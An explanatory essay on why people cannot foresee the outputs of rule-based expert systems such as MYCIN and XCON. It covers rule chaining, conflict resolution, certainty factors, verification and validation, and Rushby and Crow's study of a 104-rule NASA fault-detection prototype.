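# Why people cannot predict an expert system's output, and when a static rule base can be checked

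## What is an expert system, and what would it take to predict or check one?

An expert system is a computer program that applies written knowledge of a narrow field to individual cases, to give advice or make decisions that would otherwise require a specialist. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) take "expert" to imply narrow specialization as well as competence, and they attribute much of these programs' success to that narrowness. Two of the best known, from the 1970s and early 1980s, are MYCIN, which advised doctors on diagnosing and treating infections, and XCON, which worked out how the parts of a customer's computer order should fit together.

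Both keep their knowledge mainly as if-then rules. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN project's book, defines rule-based systems as expert systems that represent knowledge mainly in "simple conditional sentences". A typical rule is that a gram-negative rod (a type of bacterium that laboratories identify by staining) in the blood is likely to be *E. coli*. A doctor can read that rule, dispute it and ask for a change. Predicting what several hundred such rules will do together is harder, and understanding why requires knowing how a program runs them.

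### How the rules run

Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divide such a program into three parts. The *rule base* is the set of if-then rules. The *working memory* holds the facts known or concluded so far in a run. For instance, one MYCIN entry records that organism 1 is *E. coli* with certainty 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. The *inference engine* decides which rules apply to the current facts and carries out those rules.

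In each cycle, the engine compares the rules' conditions with working memory, selects a rule whose conditions hold, and carries out that rule's action, which usually adds or changes a fact. Carrying out the action is called *firing* the rule. The cycle repeats with the changed memory until no rule is left to fire. In the pure form of the design, no rule calls another directly. A rule affects other rules only by changing the facts in working memory, which any rule can match.

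A benefits office with three rules will do as a small example:

- R1: if the person has a low income, add "eligible".
- R2: if the person is a student, and "exempt" is not in memory, add "refused".
- R3: if the person has a dependent child, add "exempt".

For a person with a low income who is not a student and has no children, working memory starts with one fact, "low income". R1 needs only that fact. R2 needs "student" and R3 needs "dependent child", and both are missing. So the engine fires R1, which adds "eligible" to memory. On the next cycle, R2 and R3 still lack their facts, and firing R1 again would add nothing new, so the run ends with the output "eligible". *Hand emulation* means working through a system's steps in this way, with pencil and paper, to get its output for one input.

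The second condition of R2 holds when a fact is missing. Programmers often use such conditions. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give a rule for laying out bricks by size. It picks up a brick only if the heap contains no larger one and the hand is empty, so from bricks of size 10, 30 and 20 it takes the 30 first. "Not in memory" means that the engine has not recorded the fact so far, though it may add it later in the run.

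Sometimes several rules could fire in the same cycle. For example, a person with a low income and a dependent child satisfies both R1 and R3. The engine picks one by a method called *conflict resolution*, which differs between engines. Davis and King list several methods, including taking the rule that comes first in a fixed order, the most specific rule, or the rule that matches the most recently updated fact. According to *Pattern-directed Inference Systems*, an engine that prefers old facts explores many lines of reasoning side by side, while one that prefers new facts follows a single line to its end. The choice makes no difference for R1 and R3, because neither rule writes or removes anything that the other needs. But the method is part of the engine and is not stated in the three rules, so a person who has read only the rules lacks part of what determines a run.

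The run above used *forward chaining*, which goes from facts to conclusions, as XCON does. *Backward chaining* starts from a question, such as whether to refuse someone. The engine looks for rules that conclude "refused" and finds R2. R2 needs "student", which no rule can supply, so the engine asks the user. R2 also depends on "exempt", so that becomes a new goal, and the engine finds R3 and asks about a dependent child. MYCIN chains backward, but it generally runs every rule relevant to a goal instead of stopping at the first success. Davis and King say this is because a doctor wants all the possibilities considered.

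A neural network has no rule base. It passes numbers through layers of simple units, which combine them using stored numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically from examples. A single weight, unlike a single rule, is not a claim that a specialist could read and dispute.

### Emulating, foreseeing and checking

Predicting an expert system can refer to three different tasks. The first is to emulate the system by hand, carrying out each of its steps. The second is to foresee the output for a given input without going through the steps. The third is to establish that a statement about the output, called a *property*, holds for every permitted input. In the strict sense, checking a system means this third task.

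Anyone who has the rules, the engine's method and the facts of the case can in principle emulate an expert system by hand. This takes patience and accuracy but no insight, though it can be a great deal of work. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes an early version of XCON under the name R1, which is unrelated to rule R1 above. The system had 772 rules, and over 50 orders it fired an average of 1,056 rules per order, in about two and a half minutes of processor time. A clerk who reread all 772 rules before each firing would make about 815,000 comparisons for a single order. At ten seconds each, these would take about 2,260 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A clerk who skipped the rules for other parts of the job would need far less time, but would still have to get about a thousand steps right.

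Applying a set of rules by hand without mistakes is hard, even for the person who wrote them. In 1952 Alan Turing played a game of chess by working through, on paper, rules that he and David Champernowne had written for a future computer. Each move took him fifteen minutes or more. The rules scored chess positions and were not an expert system, but tracing an expert system by hand is the same kind of labor. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes how the software company ChessBase programmed the rules half a century later. The program needed less than five milliseconds per move, and it departed from Turing's recorded moves in ten places. The team suspected its own code, but a separate version by the computer chess pioneer Ken Thompson produced most of the same departures. Champernowne had admitted that he and Turing were probably "a bit slapdash" and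 must have made a number of slips.

Turing first departed from his rules on move one, when he advanced his king's pawn two squares. The rules score that move at 4.2. Advancing the pawn one square scores 4.4, because a term for king safety outweighs the smaller credit for the pawn's advance. Mathias Feist, who wrote the ChessBase program, thinks Turing saw the smaller credit, assumed everything else was equal, and didn't add up the scores. If Feist is right, Turing was predicting the output of his own rules at that point instead of calculating it, and he got it wrong.

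People's ability to foresee what a very strong system will do is limited in principle. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes the argument using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot know them, at least without a machine's help. A reader objects in a comment under the entry that a person could predict the moves by working through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper, but grants that the time needed would be unfeasible. This objection doesn't conflict with the principle, which is about foresight rather than emulation.

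The argument from superior skill explains only part of why people cannot predict an expert system's output. A specialist may know more medicine than MYCIN's rules contain and still be unable to predict which conclusion the rules will produce for a given patient. Turing's pawn is another example, because his rules produced rather poor chess.

We can check some properties of an expert system without emulating a run. For example, the three rules guarantee that the office never refuses anyone who is not a student. Only R2 writes "refused", and it requires "student". No rule writes "student", so that fact can be in memory only if it was true of the person at the start. The property therefore holds for every input, whatever the method of conflict resolution. The proof would still work if we added ten thousand rules about income, housing and children, as long as none of them wrote "refused" or "student".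 Nobody could then foresee the full output for an ordinary applicant, but we could still check the property by searching the rules for those two words.

So people may still be able to check a system whose outputs they cannot foresee. Foreseeing an output requires a person to keep track of everything that bears on that case, while checking a property only requires reasoning about the parts of the system that could break it, and a machine can do the searching. Checking can still be hard, because 30 yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion possible inputs, and some properties have no shortcut as convenient as the one above. Emulating the system on paper doesn't help much, since each correct run settles only one input.

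Engineers often have to rely on well-founded confidence in a system when they can't predict its outputs or prove that it will succeed. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) points out that Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing the moves it would make against Kasparov. They had reasoned about how it searched possible continuations, which gave them good but abstract grounds to believe that the search was effective and directed at winning. This belief was about the right thing, the result of the game, but it was weaker than a proved property. It did not rule out a loss, and Deep Blue lost the first game of the 1997 match.

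### Static and learning systems

A proof about a rule base applies only to the particular rules it covers, so it matters whether they change. In a *static system*, the rules, or the weights in a neural network, do not change while the system is in use. Working memory changes during a run, but the system is still static because the next case starts afresh with the same rules. People may edit a static system between uses, and each edit produces a new version. XCON was static by this definition, although Bobrow and colleagues report that its developers expanded it from about 700 rules to about 3,500. Anything established about one version would have needed rechecking for the next.

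A *learning system* changes its own rules or weights while in use. Davis and King reproduce a small one, a program by Donald Waterman that adds single-digit numbers. It starts with five rules. While working out 4 + 2, it writes seven more. Six record which digit follows which, and the seventh records that 4 + 2 is 6. It places the new rules ahead of the old ones, so the same question takes one step the next time. If someone had checked the five original rules, seven of the program's twelve rules would still be unchecked after one sum.

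### Verification and validation

Engineers divide quality assurance into verification and validation. *Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do. *Validation* means showing that the system gives answers that are right for its purpose. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes the questions the engineer Barry Boehm used in 1984 to distinguish them, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Lydiard, reviewing the field for knowledge-based systems, complains that writers often use the terms interchangeably and that each redefines them.

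A verified system can still make wrong decisions. Suppose the benefits office's specification says to refuse students unless they have a dependent child. An engineer might prove that some version of the rules does this for every applicant, which would complete the verification. But if the law also exempts students with disabilities, the system will wrongly refuse those without a dependent child. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, attribute the problem to an expert system being both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge. The model may be wrong even when the software is fully verified. They add that developers tend to start from a prototype and expand it as they come to understand the task, so there may be no settled specification to verify against.

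Proving a property of a system counts as verification, but validation needs evidence from outside the system, usually the judgment of specialists. For XCON, McDermott reports that six experts spent one to two hours on each of the 50 test orders and found 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. The developers corrected the rules responsible, and the system then configured all 50 orders correctly. That is good evidence about those orders and some evidence about similar ones. In medicine the standard is less firm, because experts disagree about how to state what they know. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that nobody in such a field can guarantee that the rules are correct and complete, and it does not blame the experts who supplied them.

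## Why can a reader who understands every rule still not foresee the output?

A reader who understands every rule in an expert system still has to work out what follows from the rules together, and several features of rule bases make this hard. Turing (1950) called it a fallacy to assume that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. He blamed this fallacy for the view of some critics of machine intelligence that a machine can never take us by surprise. That view went further than Ada Lovelace, who wrote in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines surprised him often, largely because he worked out what to expect hurriedly and took risks.

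### The number of cases

In the benefits office described earlier, a low income leads to "eligible" (R1), being a student leads to "refused" unless "exempt" is in memory (R2), and a dependent child leads to "exempt" (R3). Three yes-or-no facts make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant. With an engine that always fires R3 before R2, they get these decisions:

| Low income | Student | Dependent child | Decision |
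|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none |
| yes | no | no | eligible |
| no | yes | no | refused |
| no | no | yes | none |
| yes | yes | no | eligible and refused |
| yes | no | yes | eligible |
| no | yes | yes | none |
| yes | yes | yes | eligible |

Each rule looks reasonable, yet three kinds of applicant get no decision, and a childless student with a low income is both eligible and refused. Turing gave a similar example, in which a driver has one rule for a red light and another for a green one, and a faulty signal shows both. He wrote that it may be safest to stop, but that this decision could well cause further difficulty later.

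A table of every possible input for *n* yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ rows, so each new fact doubles its size. Someone who looked at one row per second would need 12 days for 20 facts, 34 years for 30 and about 35,000 years for 40. The number of rows matters when the facts interact in ways that no short summary covers. By contrast, a program that rejects a form whenever any of its 60 boxes is empty has 2⁶⁰ possible inputs, but anyone can predict what it will do.

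### Chaining

Rules interact partly because one rule's conclusion can be a condition of another. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, gives an example from the system in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defenses against infection, and the doctor answered no. Rule 343 therefore concluded that the patient was not immunosuppressed. Rule 395 then concluded that the patient had not received corticosteroids, although the doctor had said nothing about steroids. That ruled out Rule 543, which treats steroid use as evidence that *E. coli* or certain other bacteria are causing a case of meningitis.

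A reader of Rule 543 can see that steroids matter, but not that the answer to a more general question, two rules away, can determine MYCIN's conclusion about them. If someone deleted Rule 395, MYCIN would need another way to get the information about steroids, and Rule 543 might then fire. That could change the list of suspected bacteria, even though Rule 395 mentions neither bacteria nor meningitis.

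The facts in the middle of a chain can also change meaning as authors attach new rules to them. Clancey found that "significance" in MYCIN had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. He notes that the program can still perform correctly with such a vague term, but people find the rules harder to understand and change.

Davis and King contrast a rule base with an ordinary program, where the text shows which step comes next. To follow a rule base the same way, a reader has to keep all of the system's working memory in mind and scan the whole rule set at every cycle. They conclude that even for very simple tasks, reviewing the rules may not reveal the system's overall behavior.

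### Order

The output in the last row of the table depends on the order in which the engine fires the rules. A student with a low income and a dependent child satisfies the conditions of all three rules at the start. If R3 fires first, it adds "exempt", which blocks R2, and R1 then adds "eligible", so the result is "eligible" alone. If R2 fires first, "exempt" is not yet in memory, so R2 adds "refused". R3 adds "exempt" afterwards, but that doesn't remove "refused", and R1 still adds "eligible", so the result is both "refused" and "eligible".

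The result depends on the engine's conflict resolution. An engine that takes rules in their written order fires R2 before R3. An engine that fires the most specific rule first does the same, because R2 has two conditions and the others have one each. If the engine first fires the rule that matches the newest fact, the result can depend on the order in which the clerk enters the facts. Entering "student" last gives both decisions, while entering "dependent child" last gives only "eligible".

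Backward chaining avoids the conflict here because the engine tries R3 before it finishes with R2. Davis and King say that rule order is usually unimportant in systems of this type, such as MYCIN. In other systems it can be critical. They mention a family of programs that simulate a psychological experiment on memory, some of which differ only in the positions of two rules yet behave very differently. In Waterman's small program for adding digits, moving the fifth rule to the front would stop the program from adding at all. A fault in rule order also occurred in a working NASA program.

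A fixed order also lets authors leave conditions out of rules. Suppose an office lists "if the person is under 18, refer to the children's team" first, and then "if the person has no income, pay the full rate", with an engine that stops after one decision. The second rule applies only to adults, but its text does not mention age. Davis and King call such a dependency implicit context. A reader who takes the second rule literally will wrongly predict full payment for a child with no income, and moving that rule to the top would cause the system to make that payment.

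### Absence and deletion

When rules only add facts, and their conditions only require facts to be present, a new fact can lead to more conclusions but can't remove any. Logicians call such reasoning *monotonic*. In such a system, the order in which rules fire doesn't affect the final set of facts, provided the engine continues until no rule can add anything. A reader can also trust each rule separately, because if its conditions hold, its conclusion will end up in memory.

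R2 is an exception to this pattern because one of its conditions requires a fact to be missing. Adding the fact that a student has a child can therefore remove a refusal. So can adding a rule that grants "exempt" to veterans, even if R2 itself is unchanged. To know when R2 will fire, a reader has to know every rule that could write "exempt" and whether those rules run before R2.

One such rule in MYCIN, Rule 086, applies if the program does not know whether an organism needs oxygen and the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago. It then suggests two possibilities for how the organism responds to oxygen. Clancey explains that the engine tries this rule only after all the ordinary rules on the subject, so it fires only if none of them has reached a conclusion. The rule is a sensible fallback with only two short conditions, but whether it fires depends on the results of all those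 other rules.

Rules that delete facts make the output even harder to foresee, because memory no longer shows everything that happened. Suppose the benefits office adds R4, "if 'exempt' is in memory, delete 'refused'", to repair the conflict over students with children. It also has R5, "if 'refused' is in memory, send a refusal letter". For the student with a low income and a child, the rules might fire in the order R2, R5, R3, R4, R1. Memory then contains "eligible" and not "refused", but the system has already sent the refusal letter.

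### Weights

Most of MYCIN's rules do not reach their conclusions with certainty. Each such rule carries a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 that states how strongly its conditions support or oppose its conclusion. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, describes this method as the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems. When a rule's conditions are themselves uncertain, the engine takes the certainty of the weakest one and multiplies it by the rule's factor. If two rules then contribute *x* and *y* to the same conclusion, the engine combines them as follows:

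- If both are positive, the result is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*).
- If one is positive and the other negative, the result is (*x* + *y*) / (1 − the smaller of |*x*| and |*y*|).
- If both are negative, the engine drops the minus signs, uses the first formula and makes the result negative.

Suppose two rules support *E. coli* with certainty factors of 0.4 and 0.3. Together they give 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. A third rule opposes it with −0.5, so the total becomes 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16. The order in which the rules are combined doesn't change the total. Many of MYCIN's conditions accept a fact only if its certainty is above 0.2, so rules with such a condition on *E. coli* would not fire. If the third rule's factor were −0.45, the total would be 0.13 / 0.55, or about 0.24, and those rules could fire. A difference of 0.05 in one rule can therefore determine whether MYCIN uses every rule that depends on *E.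 coli* in this way.

MYCIN's developers did not foresee all the effects of this arithmetic. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the MYCIN project's book, an earlier version of the engine added up the support and the opposition separately, then subtracted the opposition from the support. If eight or nine favorable rules brought the support to 0.999, a single opposing rule of 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199, just under the cutoff. This occasionally led to wrong conclusions. Without altering any medical rule, the developers changed the engine to use the formula above, which gives more than 0.99 for the same evidence.

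Rewriting a rule in a logically equivalent form can also change its effect. In ordinary logic, "if A or B or C, then D" means the same as three separate rules, one for each condition. But if every rule has a certainty factor of 0.4 and all three conditions are certain, the single rule gives D a certainty of 0.4, while the three separate rules raise it to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.784 as each is applied.

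In 1976 the team argued by e-mail about whether weighted rules could remain independent pieces of knowledge. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, used factors as low as 0.05. Two rules with factors of 0.1 and 0.15 each fall short of the cutoff, but together they reach 0.235 and pass it. Clancey objected that changing factors in this range affects which other rules fire. He also doubted that anyone could weigh a small piece of evidence without knowing the rest of the case. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming Yu's system. Yu answered that he had separated only conditions he believed were independent.

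Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, examine what such independence would require and distinguish two properties that people had treated as one. A rule base has *syntactic modularity* if an author can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others. It has *semantic modularity* if doing so also leaves the others as true as before. For example, the rule "If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect" stays true whatever else an author adds. Rules with certainty factors are syntactically modular, but Heckerman and Horvitz argue that they are rarely semantically modular.

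One of their examples uses three urns. The first contains a white ball and a black ball, the second only white and the third only black. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball and puts it back. If the ball is black, the chance that this is the mixed urn is still one in three, so the rule "if black, then the mixed urn" should have a factor of 0. But if an earlier draw from the same urn was white, a black ball proves that it is the mixed urn. The factor should then be 1, but the rule can hold only one number.

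The difficulty extends beyond urns. For one number to be right in all circumstances, the pieces of evidence must be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman and Horvitz show that this generally fails when there are more than two competing hypotheses, as is normal in medical diagnosis. It also fails when one piece of evidence has two possible causes. Their follow-up paper, *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, gives the example of a man whose neighbor phones to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. The call supports burglary with a factor of 0.8, but the factor should be only 0.1 if the radio has reported an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. A rule writer can add a separate rule for each combination of clues, but the number of rules may grow exponentially with the number of clues.

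An expert who supplies a factor of 0.8 has some ordinary situation in mind, but MYCIN's engine applies the number in every situation. A reader who can do the arithmetic may agree with each rule separately and still have good reason to reject the total. Rules without weights are safer only if the reasoning is monotonic, an assumption the follow-up paper makes explicit. For example, R2 has no weight, but a new rule about veterans can still change what it does.

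### What the authors left out

Clancey built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. While building it, he noticed that the rules contained the experts' conclusions but did not state their plan for reaching them.

Rule 535 suggests two possible bacteria if all five of its conditions hold: the infection is meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The order of these conditions would make no difference in logic, but it matters in MYCIN because the engine works through them from first to last and pursues each unknown one as a goal. The program therefore establishes that the patient has meningitis before it considers whether the cause is bacterial, and it does both before it asks about alcohol. Doctors would recognize this order, from general to specific, as a sensible plan,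 but no rule states it. The age condition is there to keep the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but in the text of the rule it looks just like the medical evidence.

Other parts of the order are arbitrary. MYCIN tries the rules for a given goal by number, and the numbers reflect when the developers entered them. Someone who sees a question about surgery followed by one about crowded housing cannot tell whether a doctor planned that sequence or it simply resulted from the order in which the rules were entered.

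The rules also omit the medical reasons behind them. One rule prohibits prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. A doctor who knows this might still prescribe it if the infection threatened the child's life, but someone who knows only the rule has no basis for making the exception. When Clancey and his colleagues reorganized MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the people who had written the rules to work out what the rules were for.

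### Similar inputs, different outputs

People who cannot work out a system's output may try to infer it from cases they have already seen. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, warns that this is very risky, because very similar inputs may produce "wildly different outputs". He attributes the instability partly to conflict resolution, which can be sensitive to small variations in the form of the input, and partly to measures of uncertainty. The clerk's typing order is a small example of the first cause, and the cutoff at 0.2 is a small example of the second.

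Turing wrote a short program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for an untried number from its earlier outputs. Expert systems are usually more regular, and their users can read the rules, but a run of correct answers still does not show where the output will next change sharply.

How often small differences matter depends on the system. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested MYCIN on ten meningitis cases after rounding the certainty factors in its rules to coarser scales. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1 (and the matching negative values), the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons for this stability: MYCIN's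 chains of rules were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug can treat many organisms.

That is good evidence that MYCIN's treatment advice did not depend on finely tuned numbers. It is weaker evidence about other systems, because broad-spectrum drugs were one of the main reasons for the stability and some fields don't have them. Rushby recommends testing each system by making small changes to its inputs and factors, and running the same case under different methods of conflict resolution. He adds that a small change in input should sometimes change the output sharply, because similar symptoms can call for different diagnoses.

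### What a trace explains

One reply is that nobody needs to foresee the output if the program can explain it afterwards. MYCIN could produce a *trace*, a record of the rules behind its questions and conclusions. When MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type "why" to see which rule needed the answer, and type it again to see what that rule was for. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and other users are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

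A trace of a single run shows the chain from "compromised host" to steroids that someone reading Rule 543 would miss, and it saves the reader from emulating the system by hand. MYCIN could also answer some questions about what it had not done. When asked whether it had considered steroids, it cited Rule 543 and the condition that had failed.

But a trace can show only what is in the rules and the run. MYCIN could not explain why it looked into meningitis before bacteria, or why a rule was medically sound, because nobody had recorded the reasons. Recording them would help people interpret and improve a rule but would not prove it correct, as Clancey (1993) later stressed in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. Rushby also points out that a user who learns that the program ignored an important piece of information may suspect a gap in its rules, but the explanation facilities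 of the time mostly justified the decision and did not alert users to such weaknesses.

A trace also leaves out the runs that did not happen. Suppose the engine that prefers the newest fact is assessing the student with a low income and a child. If the clerk enters "dependent child" last, the trace lists R3 and R1 and ends with "eligible". The trace is accurate, but it doesn't show that the engine would have refused the same applicant if the clerk had entered "student" last.

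## What happened when engineers tried to understand real rule bases?

Engineers have had these difficulties with small rule bases as well as very large ones. Two specialists in software verification studied a NASA prototype with only 104 rules and could not work out from the rules why it gave correct answers. XCON, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, did its job well, but it grew to thousands of rules and its maintainers found it harder and harder to change.

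### A 104-rule program for an astronaut's backpack

The Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack with 24 small gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside a spacecraft. It had two sets of control electronics and thrusters, side A and side B. If one side failed, the astronaut could fly on the other, but if both failed, the spacecraft had to rescue the astronaut. Astronauts had to find and isolate faults by hand, which limited how they could use the backpack. Engineers at McDonnell Douglas therefore built a prototype to do this automatically for a simplified model of the backpack. They wrote it in CLIPS, a forward-chaining rule language from NASA's Johnson Space Center.

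In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) used this prototype to try out methods for verifying rule-based software. Its developers had meant it only as a demonstration and had not tested it exhaustively, so Rushby and Crow expected to find some faults.

The program's job is simple. For each command from the astronaut, it compares the thrusters that should come on with those that each side's electronics have actually switched on. If side A's do not match, the program marks side A as suspect and changes to backup mode, in which one side alone runs all the working thrusters. It then tests the sides in that mode and chooses one to fly on. If both fail, it calls for help.

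Of the 104 rules, 73 list the correct thrusters for each command, 14 handle recovery from a fault, 7 test the tanks and thrusters, and 10 print messages or run the demonstration. One of the 73 deals with a positive pitch, a rotation that tips the astronaut forward or back. In simplified form, the rule adds "failure" and "suspect A" to working memory if both sides are on, positive pitch is the only command, and side A has thruster B1 or F3 off or some other thruster on. Nearly all of the other 72 have the same form, with different commands and thrusters. Together they amount to a lookup table, and a reader who understands one can read the rest.

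The recovery rules puzzled Rushby and Crow. Suppose side A fails its first test. One recovery rule turns side B off, so that side A runs alone in backup mode, and deletes the fact "failure". Another declares side A sound if side A is suspect, side B is off and "failure" is not in memory. The first rule has just made all of this true. Judging by the rules, then, the program seems to approve side A at once, without testing it again. But when they ran the program, it correctly found faults in suspect sides. Even after what they call an exhaustive study of the rules, they could not reconcile this behavior with their understanding of the code.

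They found the answer by experiment. Turning side B off also satisfies some of the conditions of 12 other rules, which test side A in backup mode. If side A is still using the wrong thrusters, one of these test rules can fire in the same cycle as the approval rule. If the test rule fires first, it puts "failure" back in memory, which blocks the approval rule. If the approval rule fires first, the program marks side A as sound.

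CLIPS lets developers give rules different priorities, but these rules had the same priority. When one fact triggers several rules of equal priority, the CLIPS documentation does not guarantee which fires first. The version that Rushby and Crow ran happened to fire the earlier rule in the program first, and the developers had put the test rules before the recovery rules.

Rushby and Crow then put the recovery rules first. They gave the program a side A that was faulty in both modes, along with a command for negative pitch. The two versions fired these rules:

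| Step | Test rules typed first | Recovery rules typed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First test: side A's thrusters are wrong | First test: side A's thrusters are wrong |
| 2 | Switch side A to backup mode | Switch side A to backup mode |
| 3 | Backup test: side A's thrusters are wrong | Declare side A sound |
| 4 | Declare side A faulty | Declare side B sound too |
| 5 | Report the failure of side A | |

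The reordered version contains exactly the same rules as the original, but it approves a faulty side that it never tested in backup mode. A trace would not reveal the mistake, because the test rules fire only when they find a mismatch, so a passed test leaves no record. When both sides are sound in backup mode, the original program also goes straight from the switching rule to the approval rule, as the reordered version does here.

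Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem either. Rushby and Crow ran thousands of automatically generated cases, but their version of CLIPS chose between these rules the same way every time. They suggested adding a testing mode to CLIPS that orders such rules randomly, which would have exposed the dependence after a few runs.

The developers' mistake was understandable. They seem to have assumed that earlier rules always run first, and Rushby and Crow comment that nothing in the developers' experience with this version of CLIPS would have contradicted that. The assumption was not quite true even in this version, because when one rule required a specific fact and another accepted any fact of that type, CLIPS always ran the two in the same order, wherever they stood in the program. Another version of CLIPS could have treated the test and approval rules differently, and the program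 would then have failed completely. Rushby and Crow therefore call it a "dangerous delusion" that people can understand rule-based programs without knowing how the engine executes them.

They had hoped to verify that the program performs the steps of its procedure in the right order. They thought this would be fairly easy if the rules recorded each stage directly, for example by replacing the fact "state 3" with "state 7" after a successful test. But the prototype represents its current stage by a combination of about ten separate flags, such as "side A on" and "suspect B", and every fault-handling rule uses at least two of them. The test rules record only failures, so the approval rule has to treat a side as having passed if no "failure" is recorded. The attempt failed because the correct sequence depended on a choice that CLIPS did not guarantee.

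### Other errors, and a rewrite in BASIC

Rule order is one of 11 errors Rushby and Crow list. Another is that the program loops endlessly if it receives no command. If it receives several commands at once, no test rule applies, so it reports that the backpack is working without testing anything. In one such case, the astronaut's controls called for a rotation and a sideways or vertical movement together, while automatic attitude hold was on but the gyroscope it depends on was off. Side A had switched on one downward thruster and side B had switched on two. The program fired five rules and reported that both sides were on and that the test was complete.

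The developers had documented that there would be only one command at a time, but did not make the program check it. Rushby and Crow thought a program should at least not appear to work normally when its basic assumptions are false. This matters most for a program whose job is to catch malfunctions, because a malfunction can also produce nonsensical commands.

Some of the other errors were typing mistakes. One rule writes "checking thruster", while others look for "checking thrusters". A reader might not notice the missing letter, but CLIPS treats these as unrelated facts. At least one test rule fires only if "checking thrusters" is absent, so the misspelled fact fails to stop it from firing. Two rules had the same name, and the rules wrote four facts that no rule used. A checking tool that came with CLIPS helped Rushby and Crow find the misspelling and the duplicate name.

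They divided the possible inputs into 11 test classes that the program should handle differently, and it failed on four. Two were the cases with no command and with several commands. In the other two, the suspect side worked in backup mode, and the program reported that both sides worked separately before it had tested the other one. It then tested that side and recovered properly, but the first report was wrong.

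Rushby and Crow also rewrote most of the program in BASIC, a simple conventional programming language. Their version took about 100 lines, while the 97 CLIPS rules that do the same work take up nearly 1,500, not counting comments and blank lines. These counts exclude the seven rules for tanks and thrusters, and the BASIC version was only a proof of concept that they had not checked for every command. The CLIPS program is much longer because it uses 72 rules to compare expected thrusters with actual ones, which one short function can do in BASIC. The BASIC code also shows what happens both when the comparison succeeds and when it fails. Experiments with this version helped Rushby and Crow see how poorly the original handled multiple commands, which theirs rejects with an error message.

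Rushby and Crow warn that the prototype was hardly artificial intelligence. An expert system typically searches for an answer using rules of thumb, but this program follows a fixed procedure and looks up values in a table. They call the choice of application unfortunate and accept that the firing order usually matters little when people use rules for suitable problems. The study is therefore weak evidence about a system like MYCIN, but stronger evidence about procedures written as rules. Such procedures may have been common. The developers had presented their program as an expert system, and Rushby and Crow found that most of the examples in a textbook on CLIPS were similar.

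### XCON after seven years

XCON's task was better suited to rules. Digital let customers choose from many optional parts, so most of the computers it sold were unique. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, Digital had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for this task, so rewriting XCON in 100 lines of BASIC was not an option.

The early version of XCON had 772 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the system had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which is some 3,100 rules a year, or about 12 every working day. By September 1988 there were 10,129 rules, according to *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of course notes from the University of Auckland. The notes draw on *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989),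 in which Barker and O'Connor, members of Digital's own team, review a decade of building such systems.

The maintainers could not simply slow down. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) faced the same problem with a configurator they built for AT&T's telephone equipment. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, they explain that a configurator loses much of its value if customers cannot use it to order new features, so its developers have to keep pace with the products whether or not they are ready.

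The University of Auckland notes include an English version of one XCON rule, which shows why even a small change could take a lot of work. The rule puts a certain type of disk drive into a cabinet. It has 14 conditions and 5 actions. These are four of the conditions:

- The computer is not one of five named models in Digital's VAX series.
- No drive on a different type of connection, the IDC bus, is still waiting for a place.
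- No drive of the same type is waiting whose controller is closer to the processor.
- No cabinet of another type, the Unibus cabinet, has an unused space for a disk.

Five of the 14 conditions, including the last three listed here, require something to be absent, so the rule can fire only after other rules have finished. Suppose a maintainer edits the rules for the IDC bus and accidentally leaves one of its drives unplaced. The rule above then cannot fire, so the drive it should have put in a cabinet may also be left unplaced. The maintainer would see this second fault in a part of the configuration that the edit did not refer to.

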